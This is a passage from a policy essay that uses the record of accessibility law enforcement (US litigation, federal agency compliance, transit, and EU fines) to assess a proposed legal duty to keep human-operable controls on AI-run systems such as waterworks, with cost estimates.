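Bagenstos replies that businesses had already had more than 15 years to read the law, with free government advice on how to comply. If plaintiffs had to give notice, businesses could wait for a letter, make the repair and pay nothing, so soon no lawyer would bother to write one. Bagenstos adds that most of the businesses seem to have broken the law. Even a lawyer who defended them told Congress he had to tell his clients they were not in compliance. Bagenstos would accept a notice rule if Congress also allowed damages, or let lawyers collect fees whenever a suit prompted the repair.

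This explains well why lawyers don't send warnings, but it is less convincing as a defence of the results, because a business can also settle by paying the lawyer and doing little about the barrier. Damages wouldn't necessarily ease the dispute either. California allows them and has far more than its share of suits, and Vu and colleagues say that plaintiffs keep filing in federal courts there even though judges now refuse to hear the state-law claims for damages. California's record is consistent with Bagenstos's argument, since he predicted only that damages would remove the reason to sue without warning, but legislators who offer damages should probably expect a lot of litigation.

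In 2023 Kansas passed a law to discourage abusive website suits, and Missouri has adopted a similar one. Seyfarth found no cases brought under the Kansas law, although Kansas had few website suits to begin with.

### What the Supreme Court left open

Deborah Laufer, a wheelchair user in Florida, looked for hotel websites that lacked the information about accessible rooms that a federal rule requires. She sued more than 600 hotels in five years, without planning to stay at them. Hotels usually settled and paid her lawyer. The owner of an inn in Maine fought her suit, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023).

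The question was whether Laufer had standing. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury of her own. Federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether missing information on a website was enough to injure Laufer.

The Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter but never did. A lower court suspended one of Laufer's lawyers for lying to hotels about fees, a decision an appeals court later set aside on procedural grounds. After the suspension, Laufer dropped all her cases, and the justices dismissed this one because there was no longer a dispute. They acknowledged that the disagreement between the appeals courts was "very much alive".

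Only Justice Thomas answered the question, in a separate opinion. He wrote that Laufer had no standing because she was enforcing the law in general and not a right of her own, and that monitoring compliance is a job for government officials. He reasoned that an official could have told the inn about the problem and let it correct the website, whereas Laufer had no duty to use such discretion and answered to nobody for how she chose her targets. This is a serious objection to testers, but it assumes that an official would have contacted the inn.

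### Government suits and complaints

The Attorney General has stronger remedies than private plaintiffs, including damages for victims and civil penalties. When Bagenstos wrote, the penalties could reach $50,000 to $100,000. But the Department of Justice reached only 107 settlements with businesses over ten years, fewer than one a month nationwide. The small group of lawyers responsible for these cases also had to enforce the ADA against state and local governments.

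The same shortage affected how the department handled complaints. In 2000 the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, found that the department had decided not to investigate a large proportion of the complaints it received about businesses. Filing a complaint costs much less than suing, but the person who files it has no control over what happens next.

These figures are old, and more lawyers would help, but public enforcement also depends on who is in office. In September 2025 the department abandoned two planned ADA rules, one on equipment and furniture and one on pavements and other public rights of way. Seyfarth expects no new rules on either subject under the current administration.

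### A web rule that began in 2010

The department's rule on state and local government websites and apps shows how long it can take to produce an enforceable standard.

- **2010:** The department asked for comments on a web rule for both governments and businesses. It suggested deadlines of six months to two years after the final rule.
- **2016:** It asked again, this time about governments only, and suggested two to three years.
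- **2017:** It withdrew both proposals, saying that it was considering whether a specific web standard was "necessary and appropriate".
- **2023:** It started again with a new proposal.
- **April 2024:** It issued the rule. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones and special districts had until 26 April 2027.
- **April 2026:** Four days before the first deadline, it postponed the dates to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028.

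The Department of Justice gave several reasons for the delay besides its complaint about the changing WCAG pages. It had overestimated how much staff and technology governments would have. School associations had told it that many districts would need to hire people, and small governments lacked technical experts. The department had also hoped technology would do more of the work, but it judged that generative AI couldn't yet reliably repair large numbers of inaccessible documents.

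The department also feared a wave of lawsuits against state and local governments that had missed the deadline, since people can sue them under the ADA. It suggested that foreigners might pay for suits to disrupt American government, but it cited only general material on foreign-funded litigation and no accessibility case of that kind.

Disability groups had argued against a delay in 2025, when others began asking for one. The National Federation of the Blind wrote that the rule had already gone through 14 years of consideration and was a compromise between disabled people's needs and governments' resources. A government that couldn't comply could plead undue burden. Organisations led by the Association on Higher Education and Disability added that a delay would penalise colleges that had worked to meet the deadline and keep disabled students from taking full part in their courses.

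The department answered that the years spent on the rule were irrelevant to whether governments could meet the date, and that a government would have to spend money to prove undue burden. Both points are fair, but the claim that "technology still needs time to advance" could justify a postponement in any year, and the department admitted that in the meantime disabled people may have to request accessible documents and wait for them. Its fear of lawsuits also shows a weakness of private enforcement, since a government is under more pressure to delay a standard when people can more easily sue over it.

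The new compliance dates still stood on 28 November 2026, according to *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026). If they hold, small governments will have to comply almost 18 years after the department first asked for comments. A rule about AI in waterworks that took this long could become obsolete several times over before it applied.

### Procurement

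The web rule covers whatever a government offers the public "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A city that buys an online payment system is therefore responsible if blind residents can't use it, so it has a reason to demand accessibility before signing the contract. Nordqvist says this concerns software suppliers long before launch. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, warns that the timeline is tight even with the extra year.

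Procurement lets the buyer act before anyone meets a barrier, and without a lawsuit. One large customer can also get a product changed for the many smaller ones that use it. But this works only if the buyer checks that the product is accessible. In June 2026, France's court of auditors recommended that public bodies use model clauses to require accessibility in their contracts, which suggests that many still leave it out more than 20 years after the country's main disability law.

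A city could buy a control system for its waterworks in the same way and withhold part of the payment until the crew had run the plant without the AI. This would also help small utilities, which have little power over suppliers individually but could agree on a common contract. It wouldn't help if the utility itself wanted to save money on controls for human operators.

### Europe's first year and a half

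The European Accessibility Act makes national regulators its main enforcers. They can inspect products and services on their own initiative, and they usually give a business time to fix problems before they fine it or restrict its product or service. Fines can reach €100,000 in Germany and €1 million in Spain, according to Level Access (2026).

The fines so far have been very small. In the second quarter of 2026, the Czech Trade Inspection Authority checked the accessibility of 47 online shops and found violations in ten. It fined four companies €800 to €1,000 each for not publishing the required accessibility statement. According to Level Access, these were the first publicly reported fines under the act. The authority screens shops before choosing which to inspect (ČOI, 2026), so these results don't show how common violations are.

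Other regulators have mostly given advice and asked questions. By June 2026 Austria had opened 84 proceedings without imposing a penalty. Of the 74 still pending, the regulator had started 36 itself, 22 of them involving banking providers. Sweden received 124 complaints from the public and began by checking only the home page, a product page and the search function of larger shops. France's consumer authority is now inspecting shopping sites, with the first results due in early 2027, according to Deboisière (2026) in *Accessibilité numérique*.

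Businesses also have to report their own failures to the regulators. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, says that the German authority has begun questioning companies that reported failures in 2025. These reports let a small staff identify companies to check with little effort, though a company that doesn't report may escape notice for longer. The German authority plans to find some of those companies by running automated tests on websites.

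The toughest decision so far came from a private suit. Four French disability organisations sued the retailers Auchan, Carrefour, E. Leclerc and Picard. On 4 June 2026 a court in Caen ordered Carrefour to make its shopping site and app fully accessible within six months or pay €500 for each day after that. Carrefour's own audit had found that it met 71% of the accessibility criteria. The company argued that the court should ask whether disabled people could actually use the service, but the judge insisted on checking each criterion.

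A court in Lille had dismissed the case against Auchan a month earlier. It agreed that the site was inaccessible but ruled that the subsidiary running it was exempt because its turnover was below €250 million. The organisations had relied on a newer law with a threshold of €2 million, and they are appealing.

Carrefour's fine would come to €182,500 a year, which a large retailer could easily afford. The organisations had also asked the court to suspend the site until Carrefour repaired it, but the judge refused because this would have harmed other customers. A regulator would have even less freedom to shut down a waterworks.

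Eighteen months is too short to judge the European system. It has already shown that regulators can find violations without waiting for an injured customer, and that regulators with the power to impose large fines may be slow to do so.

### The missing plaintiff

Suppose a town's waterworks removes its manual pump controls while the AI and the taps are still working. If a customer sued in federal court, the judge would ask how the missing controls had injured her. She could answer that she was now more likely to lose her water one day, but so was everyone else in town. Justice Thomas quotes an earlier ruling that a citizen's general interest in the proper application of the law isn't enough. Laufer had a stronger case because she had looked for information and found it missing.

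Legislators could give customers a right to information. In *Havens Realty*, which Thomas discusses, a company falsely told a Black woman who was testing for discrimination that it had no apartments available. She could sue even though she was only a tester, because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information. A law could likewise entitle every customer to see the results of the utility's latest drill. If the utility refused a customer, it would be denying her something the law had promised her personally. A court would probably order the utility only to hand over the results, but the customer could then take them to the regulator or the press.

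State courts could also hear these cases, since they don't have to follow the federal rule on standing. Plaintiffs in New York have already moved website cases to state court because federal judges had become stricter. A state legislature might let any resident sue over missing controls, or leave this to consumer organisations, as disability organisations did in the French cases. German law lets competitors take action against a business with an inaccessible website. That could work for taxi companies, but a waterworks usually has no competitors.

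Even with the right to sue, outsiders would struggle to find violations. Laufer could check a Maine hotel's website from her home in Florida, but testing a handwheel requires entering the pump house, and a utility has good security reasons to keep strangers out. Lawyers who depended on fees would look for violations they could prove cheaply, such as a missing drill report. They might succeed in making utilities publish reports, but they couldn't tell whether the drills had been realistic.

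### Inspection and licensing

An inspector doesn't need to have been injured, and the law can give her the right to enter the plant and watch a drill. Inspection therefore makes the fourth premise much more plausible for physical controls than private suits do, if there are enough inspectors. Suppose a state has 400 utilities and four inspectors, who can each attend 40 drills a year. They would visit each utility once every two and a half years, although the draft clause requires at least one drill a year. The inspectors would also need to understand control systems. The Czech authority already ranks checks of online shops among its most demanding in time and expertise.

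Licensing would put more of the burden on the owner. A utility would have to pass a drill before it could let an AI run its pumps. A shortage of licensing staff would keep new systems switched off, whereas a shortage of inspectors lets illegal ones stay in operation. Owners and suppliers waiting for a licence would have a strong reason to demand a decision, and perhaps to pay for more inspectors. They would also lobby for easier tests. Requiring a separate licence for every monthly software update would be unworkable.

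A licence for the AI would also let the regulator penalise a utility without closing the waterworks, by ordering it to switch the AI off and run the plant another way. But this works only if the staff can still run the plant without the AI, and the utilities that most deserved the penalty would be the least able to do so. Regulators would therefore need to hold the first drill before a utility came to depend on its AI. If a utility already depends on it, they would have to set a deadline for restoring human controls and leave the AI running in the meantime.

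The regulator might still do nothing. In some European countries, organisations can go to court if an accessibility authority fails to act, and an operability law could let water customers do the same. In an American federal court, though, those customers would again have to show how the missing controls had injured them.

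## Where accessibility mandates worked and where they failed

Builders may ignore a law even when someone has the power to enforce it, so the fourth premise depends on results as well as on regulators and courts. The results of accessibility laws vary widely. Nearly every American city bus now has a lift or a ramp, but almost all popular websites still have accessibility faults that software can detect within seconds.

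### A million home pages

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of a million leading websites every year since 2019. Its program, WAVE, checks the code of each rendered page for patterns that very probably violate WCAG, such as a picture without a description. WebAIM (2019) found such errors on 97.8% of the pages, with an average of 59.6 per page. According to yearly figures collected by Ott, the share of pages with errors fell gradually to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026. WebAIM (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier, and concludes that the web has become less accessible.

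Six kinds of error made up 96% of those that WebAIM (2025) detected. The table gives the share of home pages with each.

| Error | Effect on a visitor | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | Someone with poor eyesight can't make out the words | 85.3% | 79.1% |
| No description of an image | A blind person doesn't learn what the picture shows | 68% | 55.5% |
| Unlabelled form field | A screen reader can't announce what to type | 52.8% | 48.2% |
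| Empty link | A screen reader can't announce where the link goes | 58.1% | 45.4% |
| Empty button | A screen reader can't announce what the button does | 25% | 29.6% |
| No stated language | A screen reader may pronounce the text wrongly | 33.1% | 15.8% |

Most of these are easy to fix. Contrast has an exact formula, so a designer can check it before publishing, yet almost four pages in five failed. This suggests that a testable rule is not enough, because builders can ignore it even when violations are easy to prove.

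The percentages can overstate or understate the problem. A single low-contrast caption is enough to fail a page, and in 2025 almost a quarter of pages had five or fewer detected errors. But WebAIM estimated in 2019 that a program can detect only about 25% of possible failures, and HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a similar survey, cites a comparison in which every popular tool missed more than half of the errors. A scan can detect whether a photograph has a description but not whether the description is correct, so it would probably have passed the photograph of a plate of meat that accessiBe's product labelled as bread.

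The average home page also grew, from 782 elements (pieces of code such as a heading, an image or a button) in 2019 to 1,257 in 2025. The share of elements with an error fell from 7.6% to 4.1%, but a disabled visitor still meets nearly as many barriers per page as in 2019. WebAIM distrusts the error share as a measure because many of the added elements are only containers, which lower the share even if developers are no more careful.

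The scan covers the web as a whole, so its overall average doesn't isolate the effect of any particular law. About 45,000 of the million pages are on Russian addresses, and even in the United States judges disagree about whether the ADA covers a shop that exists only online. Comparing kinds of site is more useful. American public bodies, which do have a legal duty, use .gov addresses, and their home pages averaged 30.5 errors in 2019 and 19.6 in 2025. That is a fall of 36%, while the average for all pages fell by 14%.

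This is what one would expect if mandates helped, but government pages also carry less advertising. In 2025, pages with Google's AdSense had 29% more errors than average, so the difference can't all be credited to the law. The advantage also isn't secure. Government sites worldwide averaged 37.2 errors in 2025, and *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* (Stephenson, 2026) puts the 2026 average at 42.4.

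### The US government's own technology

Federal agencies make a fairer test, because Section 508 clearly applies to them and Congress passed its requirements almost 30 years ago. The General Services Administration (GSA) has to assess their compliance every year. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* covers 60 agencies and 152 of their components. Another 43 agencies didn't respond. On a scale from 0 to 5, agencies averaged 3.44 for procurement, 3.04 for building accessibility into their policies, 2.00 for testing and repair, and 1.96 for conformance, or whether their technology meets the standards.

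A low score can mean that products failed or that nobody checked them, so 1.96 out of 5 does not mean "39% accessible". For each agency, GSA averages nine percentages, such as the share of tested software that fully conforms and the share of the ten most-viewed public web pages that do. An agency with no system for tracking its software tests gets zero for software. An agency with 90% on six of the nine measures and no records for the other three would average 60%, or 3 out of 5, even if the unrecorded products were excellent.

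Often nobody checked. About half of agencies don't routinely test their technology, and those that submitted data had tested only part of what they own:

| Technology | Share tested in the past year | Share of tested items that fully conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% |
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% |

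Hardware has the best result, at 83%, but the least testing, with only 4% of devices tested. Agencies choose which devices to test, so the 83% is weak evidence about the rest. GSA warns that agencies which test a narrow selection often report higher conformance than those which test broadly. A waterworks that could choose its own drill would be similarly tempted to practise on the pump that everyone knows how to run, so an inspector should choose the drill.

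The most useful finding for an operability duty is the gap between requiring accessibility and getting it. While 48% of agencies "almost always" include accessibility requirements in their requests for bids, only about 30% almost always verify what the contractor delivers, and 27% rarely or never do. GSA found no meaningful correlation between agencies' procurement and conformance scores, but a moderate one between testing and conformance. A contract requirement seems to achieve little if the supplier can expect to be paid without a test, so a city buying a control system would have to withhold payment until the system passes one.

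Deadlines may help too. Roughly 70% of agencies set no time limit for repairing accessibility faults. Of those that did, 80–90% reported that they usually met it. GSA concludes that the main constraint is management rather than technical difficulty. That may be too strong, since an agency that knows it can repair faults quickly is more likely to set a deadline.

In the assessment, agencies also reported 979 current exceptions for products that fell short but were the best available on the market, and 45 for undue burden. About half of the agencies had no system for tracking such exceptions, and about two-thirds didn't prepare the required plans for giving disabled people another means of access. The usual excuse was that suppliers sold nothing better, although debates about accessibility law tend to focus on cost. That is a reason to put part of an operability duty on the suppliers of control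 systems.

Complaints did little to enforce the accessibility mandate. In one year, only 15 agencies received any, 136 in total, even though fewer than half of the government's most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully conformed to accessibility standards.

A few agencies did far better than the average. According to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*, the Social Security Administration was the only major agency covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act to be rated "Very High" in all five categories. The Department of Agriculture came close, and two small bodies, the National Mediation Board and the Access Board, also had perfect scores. Government Executive's *Much of the government’s technology isn’t accessible, internal report finds* notes that the Social Security Administration reported that 100% of its most-viewed technology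 conformed and that it had built accessibility into all its main functions.

The Social Security Administration's perfect result probably has more to do with how the agency is run than with the fact that it pays disability benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs also serves many disabled people, yet it rated "Low" or "Very Low" in every category, as did the Department of Justice, which enforces the ADA against others. Most of the agencies that responded have either no one in charge of Section 508 or someone who does the job part-time, for an average of nine hours a week. All these ratings rest on what agencies reported about themselves, without independent checks, so the perfect result deserves some caution.

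### Televisions and telephones

Legislators had an easier task with factory-made devices. In the 1980s, deaf television viewers had to buy a separate box to see captions. The Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990 required manufacturers and importers to include a decoder in every set with a screen of at least 13 inches made or imported for the American market from July 1993. After that, deaf viewers could get captions on an ordinary television, and so could the owners of noisy bars. But the decoder was useless without captions, just as a control panel is useless without a trained crew, and Congress had to deal with the captions separately.

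Accessibility mandates can fall behind when a product changes, as happened with telephones. Many hearing aids contain a small coil that picks up the magnetic signal from a telephone's earpiece, which lets the wearer hear the call without the noise of the room. The Hearing Aid Compatibility Act of 1988 required nearly all new wired phones to work with these coils but exempted mobile phones, which few people then owned. People soon began to switch to mobile phones, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not begin to narrow the exemption until 2003, and it did not vote to require compatibility in every new mobile model until 2024.

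### Buses

Neither of those laws has a yearly count of how many products complied, but there is one for accessible buses. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *ADA Lift- or Ramp-Equipped Transit Buses* puts the share of buses with a lift or ramp at 52.2% in 1993 and 87.2% in 2001. By 2019 it was 99.8%, according to the American Public Transportation Association's *ADA 30th Anniversary Fact Sheet*.

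The ADA achieved this mainly by regulating purchases. From August 1990, any new buses a transit agency ordered had to be accessible. If buses last 12 years and an agency replaces a twelfth of its fleet each year, all the old buses will be gone 12 years after the rule begins, without any having to be rebuilt. The actual figures are close to that. Trains usually last longer, so they took more time. According to APTA, the accessible share of light rail and streetcars rose from 41% in 1993 to only 89% in 2019.

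A passenger in a wheelchair may be unable to reach an accessible bus if the stop or the pavement leading to it is inaccessible. Metro Magazine's *Despite progress, true public transit accessibility remains elusive* points out that these stops and pavements often belong to the local municipality rather than the transit agency. Responsibility for a water network can also be divided, so a utility with excellent controls for its own pumps could still depend on a valve that belongs to the next town.

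### Rail stations

Old stations were much harder to make accessible. The ADA singled out "key" stations, such as busy ones, interchanges and the ends of lines, instead of requiring transit agencies to rebuild them all. The U.S. Code gave agencies three years to make these accessible, extendable to up to 30 where the structural work would be extraordinarily expensive. Metro Magazine reports that agencies had finished 674 of the 680 key stations by about 2018.

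The ADA's requirement to make key stations accessible eventually worked, though it took almost three decades. Key stations were only a fifth of the 3,447 stations on these systems, and 28% of all stations were still inaccessible. Many of the inaccessible stations were probably legal, because their owners had built them before the ADA and hadn't substantially altered them since. Some had become busy hubs after the agencies drew up their lists of key stations.

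Underground and elevated lines were the slowest to comply. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Stations Compliant with the Americans with Disability Act* (2015), the share of these "heavy rail" stations that complied rose from 33.7% in 2000 to 52.7% in 2013. At that rate, the last station would comply in about 2045. In 2026 the Federal Transit Administration was still offering $686 million in grants for the hundreds of older stations that disabled people couldn't use.

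Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had a simpler duty and did worse. The ADA gave it 20 years, until 26 July 2010, to make its stations accessible, and it missed the deadline. Its inspector general blamed the slow progress largely on fragmented management without clear lines of authority (Amtrak OIG, 2021). By April 2021, after 12 years of work, Amtrak had brought 74 of 386 stations into compliance (Railway Age, *New Report Assesses Amtrak’s ADA Compliance Efforts*, 2021).

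The Department of Justice waited until December 2020 to reach a settlement with Amtrak that set new milestones. Amtrak (2026) now counts 163 compliant stations out of 382, so its pace has risen from about six stations a year to 17. The settlement probably helped, but the Federal Railroad Administration also raised Amtrak's required annual spending on the work from $50 million to $75 million, and the two effects are hard to separate. Sixteen years after the deadline, 57% of the stations still don't fully comply, and Amtrak has scheduled construction through 2030.

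### Why some mandates held

The success of an accessibility mandate seems to depend more on how many designs are needed than on how many companies are responsible. Televisions and buses come from a fairly small number of manufacturers, which makes them easier to regulate than millions of websites, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Amtrak is a single company. A manufacturer can work out how to fit a ramp once and repeat it on thousands of buses. Older rail lines "aren't cookie-cutter," as an engineer who was adding lifts to six stations near Philadelphia told Metro Magazine, and an old station may need its own plan for getting a lift past foundations, pipes and other tracks.

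Many website owners also build their sites with the same few tools. In 2025, home pages made with Webflow averaged 28.4 accessibility errors, while home pages of shops using Shopify averaged 69.6. WebAIM cautions that the tool may not be the cause, and shops tend to have more complicated pages. Still, a company that supplies thousands of sites can spread a mistake as easily as a good design, so having few suppliers helps legislators only if they can make those suppliers comply.

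The best time to check whether a product meets an accessibility mandate is before the sale. A manufacturer needs FCC authorisation to sell a mobile phone in the United States, and a transit agency can refuse to accept a bus whose ramp doesn't work. Nobody has to inspect a website before it launches. Federal agencies could test what they buy, but most don't do it consistently.

A check is also more useful when the product stays the same afterwards. A bus that passes will still have its ramp in ten years, and the agency only has to maintain it. A web page can fail the day after it passes because someone has added a photograph without a text description.

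The length of the replacement cycle can help or hurt accessibility. A long cycle preserves both good and bad designs, which is why century-old stations are still a problem. Website owners change their sites so often that good work doesn't last. Buses fall between the two, because agencies replace them often enough to get rid of the old ones within a generation of vehicles, but seldom enough that one inspection covers many years of use.

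These explanations come from a handful of cases, and buses have every advantage at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each advantage contributes. Public money may matter as much as any of them. The explanations are more useful for identifying where a mandate is likely to run into difficulty than for predicting compliance.

### Controllers, cloud services and AI agents

An operability duty could apply to pump controllers, cloud services, or AI agents themselves. The entries below are rough judgements about typical products.

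| | Industrial controllers | Cloud services | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of designs | A limited range of models, but every plant connects them differently | A few huge platforms and many small ones | A few leading models, with endless combinations of instructions and tools |
| Check before use | Buyers often test a system before accepting it | Customers usually receive updates without testing them | Anyone can assemble an agent and start using it |
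| Stability | High, unless the supplier adds AI that it updates remotely | Low | Very low |
| Replacement | Often after 10 to 20 years | Continuous updating | New models every few months |

An operability duty is most likely to work for controllers, which have the most in common with televisions and buses. Legislators could require every new waterworks controller to accept commands from a person while the AI and the outside network are off. The manufacturer would solve the problem once for each model, a laboratory could test the model before sale, and even a utility that had never thought about manual control would get it.

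A duty that applied only to new controllers would take effect slowly. If controllers last 15 years and utilities replace a fifteenth of them each year, only a third will have the required feature after five years. AI could spread through waterworks much faster, because a utility can connect an AI to its old controllers without replacing them. The duty should therefore also begin when a utility makes such a connection, whatever the age of its equipment.

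A whole waterworks is more like a station, because its pumps, pipes and valves may date from several decades and engineers would have to plan the manual controls for each site. The record of key stations suggests that a regulator could get these controls installed by naming the most important plants and setting a deadline for each, if it allowed fewer and shorter extensions than the ADA did. It would also have to revise the list every few years, because a minor pumping station can become essential when a town grows, just as some quiet suburban rail stations became hubs.

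A mandate for cloud services would probably work out more like the web's. A large supplier could maintain a good human interface for thousands of customers, and a government that bought the service could test the interface after every major update and withhold payment if it failed. Without a buyer like that, suppliers would probably keep some screens for human operators to satisfy the law but let them fall behind the machine interface. Small suppliers would do worst because nobody tests them.

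A duty on AI agents themselves would be the hardest to make work. An inspector might approve an agent in March and find in April that its owner had switched to a new model and given it five more tools. At a waterworks, the law can avoid this problem by applying to the plant instead. If the crew can disconnect any agent and run the pumps, the regulator doesn't have to approve each one. An agent that handles insurance claims has no physical plant to regulate, and the software around it changes just as quickly. The insurer would need people who could still decide claims from the original records, and a regulator would have to test them on real cases, because a working interface would be weak evidence that they could do it.

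## What compliance costs

The argument's fifth premise is that builders can afford human controls if they plan for them from the start. American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, and the Department of Justice did so in detail for its 2024 rule on state and local government websites. Its figures support the premise for websites, though with some doubt about the smallest towns. They are less useful for a waterworks, where human controls also require staff and practice every year.

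### The Justice Department's estimate

The Department of Justice ran an automated checker over 482 websites belonging to a sample of 207 governments and 20 public colleges and universities. It also had accessibility experts estimate how long each of 350 types of error takes to fix. Repairing a link that doesn't work from the keyboard, for example, takes 30 minutes. The department valued that time at $109.80 an hour, twice a web developer's median wage to allow for benefits and overheads, so each link costs $54.90 to repair. Some errors need only one repair for a whole site, such as darkening the text in the style sheet, which corrects every page at once.

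Automated checkers miss many errors, so an expert also examined 14 pages by hand. The expert identified 1,204 minutes of repair work, compared with 609 identified by the automated checker, so the department almost doubled its repair estimate for every website. That adjustment, based on 14 pages, accounts for about $3 billion of the national total.

The department estimated that the initial work, including documents, captions, testing, apps and course materials, would cost 91,489 governments and colleges $16.9 billion over three years. College course materials make up a third of that. Upkeep would then cost $2.0 billion a year.

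The department estimated the benefits at $5.3 billion a year once every site complied. About 94% of this is the value of the time people save by finding things faster on accessible sites. More than half of the benefits go to people without any of the disabilities the rule mainly addresses, another example of the curb-cut effect. Their saving on websites is about 15 cents a visit, over about 18 billion visits a year.

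The benefits average $5.2 billion a year over ten years and the costs $3.3 billion, with later amounts discounted by 3% a year. Without the 15-cent savings and similar savings on apps, the benefits would be $2.7 billion a year, less than the costs. The department also lists benefits it couldn't put a dollar value on, such as equality and dignity, which are central to a civil rights law. Advocates of an operability duty could make little use of either kind of benefit, since the public doesn't use pump panels in everyday life and being able to operate one isn't a civil right.

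The cost varies greatly between governments. In the table, "small" governments are those with populations under 50,000. The figures cover websites, including their documents and videos, but not apps or course materials.

| Type of government | Average initial cost | Average upkeep per year |
|---|---|---|
| State | $4,314,044 | $431,500 |
| Large county | $699,055 | $70,000 |
| Small county | $32,380 | $3,400 |
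| Large city | $613,742 | $61,500 |
| Small city | $100,145 | $10,200 |
| Small township | $81,707 | $8,300 |
| Small school district | $104,283 | $10,600 |
| Special district | $9,462 | $1,100 |

Special districts are local bodies with a particular job, such as supplying water or fighting fires. Their average cost is low because only about a quarter of them have a website. A district with a website would pay about $35,000 at first. The department concluded that costs would stay below 1% of revenue for almost every type of government, and so would not be unduly burdensome.

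### The dispute over small governments

The Office of Advocacy at the US Small Business Administration (SBA) represents small businesses and small governments in federal rulemaking. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2023) objected that the department's averages hid the burden on the smallest places. It compared the proposed rule's cost with the revenues of 12 Minnesota cities. At $18,000 a year, the rule would cost Otsego (population 22,424) 0.2% of its revenue, Geneva (population 505) 3.8%, and Heidelberg (population 132) 47.5%.

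The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) estimated Heidelberg's costs using the average for all cities of up to 50,000 people, which is the mistake it was criticising. Heidelberg has 132 people, and its website is probably much smaller than average for that group. Still, some costs hardly shrink with population, such as buying software and finding someone who understands WCAG. The office says many towns spend $10,000 a year or less on all their information technology. Their leaders struggle to tell good accessibility vendors from bad ones, and an official in Georgia described the market as a "gold rush".

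Old documents attract many of the complaints but add less to the total cost. The office estimates that manual repair costs $3 to $40 a page. The department assumes six minutes a page, which works out to about $11. A repair specialist told the department that 20 to 25 minutes was more realistic. Under the department's method, the longer time would raise the rule's ten-year cost by only 4–6%.

Upkeep matters more. Route Fifty's *Inside the government website accessibility lobbying push* (2026) includes a letter from the National League of Cities that cites ongoing costs of $70,000 a year for small communities, about seven times the department's figure for a small city. If every small city and township paid that much, the national cost would rise by about $2.1 billion a year, roughly the rule's entire net benefit. The league represents the governments that would have to pay, so its figure may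 describe unusually expensive cases. But the department's figure is based on an assumption that upkeep costs about 10% of the initial cost.

In April 2026 the Department of Justice sided with the critics and said the compromise behind its rule had "underestimated the burden". It used the 2024 totals, rather than a new estimate, to calculate that postponing the rule for a year would save $2.8 billion. About $1.0 billion of this comes from paying the initial cost a year later, and the rest from skipping a year of upkeep.

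The department said it couldn't quantify what the public would lose from the delay, but its notice cites the 2024 analysis of a similar, longer timetable, which allows a rough comparison. Averaged over ten years, the longer timetable lowers costs by $266 million a year and benefits by $520 million a year. On these figures, the delay reduces benefits by almost twice as much as it reduces costs. The department argues that many governments would have missed the original dates, so some of the benefits would have come late anyway.

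Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, the country's main membership organisation of blind people, defended the original figures. In March he wrote in the federation's *Letter to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2026) that the rule "accurately estimates the costs and burdens". By the end of April he was arguing, in its *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule regarding ADA Title II* (2026), that the department had, if anything, overestimated them, because tools for making pages accessible were becoming simple and cheap. The rule exempts much old material, so governments can concentrate on new pages. Every year of delay lets them publish more inaccessible pages that somebody will have to repair.

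The federation sued in May, alleging in *NFB v. DOJ* (2026) that the department ignored the harm to blind people and relied on reasons its own evidence doesn't support. CCD (2026), a coalition of national disability organisations, likewise objects that the department had already considered the same information in 2024.

The federation is probably right that labour costs are falling, since AI now writes and repairs code far better than it did when the department estimated repair times. Its argument is less convincing for the smallest towns, which may struggle because nobody on staff can check a vendor's work. The rule looks affordable for most governments, but some towns may be unable to pay even though the average cost is below 1% of revenue.

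### Building access in and adding it later

The department's low estimate for upkeep, 10% of the original repair bill each year, assumes that access is cheaper to build in than to add later. Its evidence is an estimate by Level Access, an accessibility company, that the work goes three to ten times faster during development than on a finished site. If a town replaces a third of its website every year, and making new pages accessible takes between a tenth and a third as long as repairing old ones, the town will spend between 3% and 11% of its original repair bill each year. The department's figure is therefore reasonable for that town, but too low for one that publishes much more.

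A vendor's estimate is weak support for a rule of this size, and Level Access has since taken the document offline. The ADA places lighter duties on old buildings for the same reason, because widening a doorway takes a minute on an architect's drawing but requires cutting into a wall once the building is up.

Adding access later is not always expensive. The department assumed that developers could correct some errors once for a whole website. Similarly, the supplier of a pump controller could restore a missing manual mode at hundreds of plants with one software update. A missing hand valve is more like the doorway, because workers may have to dig up a street to install one.

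### The yearly cost of human controls

Once a builder has put in a wide doorway, it costs almost nothing to keep. A manual pump control is useful only if trained people are available and the equipment still works, and people lose skills they don't practise. The utility may also give up some of the AI's advantages. The cost of an operability duty therefore has three parts:

*yearly cost = design cost ÷ years of use + yearly readiness cost + performance lost*

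Suppose an AI cuts the electricity bill of a water utility with 20,000 customers by $200,000 a year and lets the plant run with four operators instead of six. The law then requires six trained people, as the draft clause might, and a three-day drill every year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the cost | Illustrative calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $900,000 for a panel, wiring and hand valves that last 15 years | $60,000 |
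| Readiness: staff | 2 extra operators at $90,000 each | $180,000 |
| Readiness: practice | 6 operators × 50 hours × $50 | $15,000 |
| Readiness: equipment | Spare parts and maintenance | $25,000 |
| Performance: simpler network | A quarter of the AI's $200,000 saving, given up so that people can run the network | $50,000 |
| Performance: drill | 3 days without the remaining $150,000 saving | $1,233 |
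| Total | | $331,233 |

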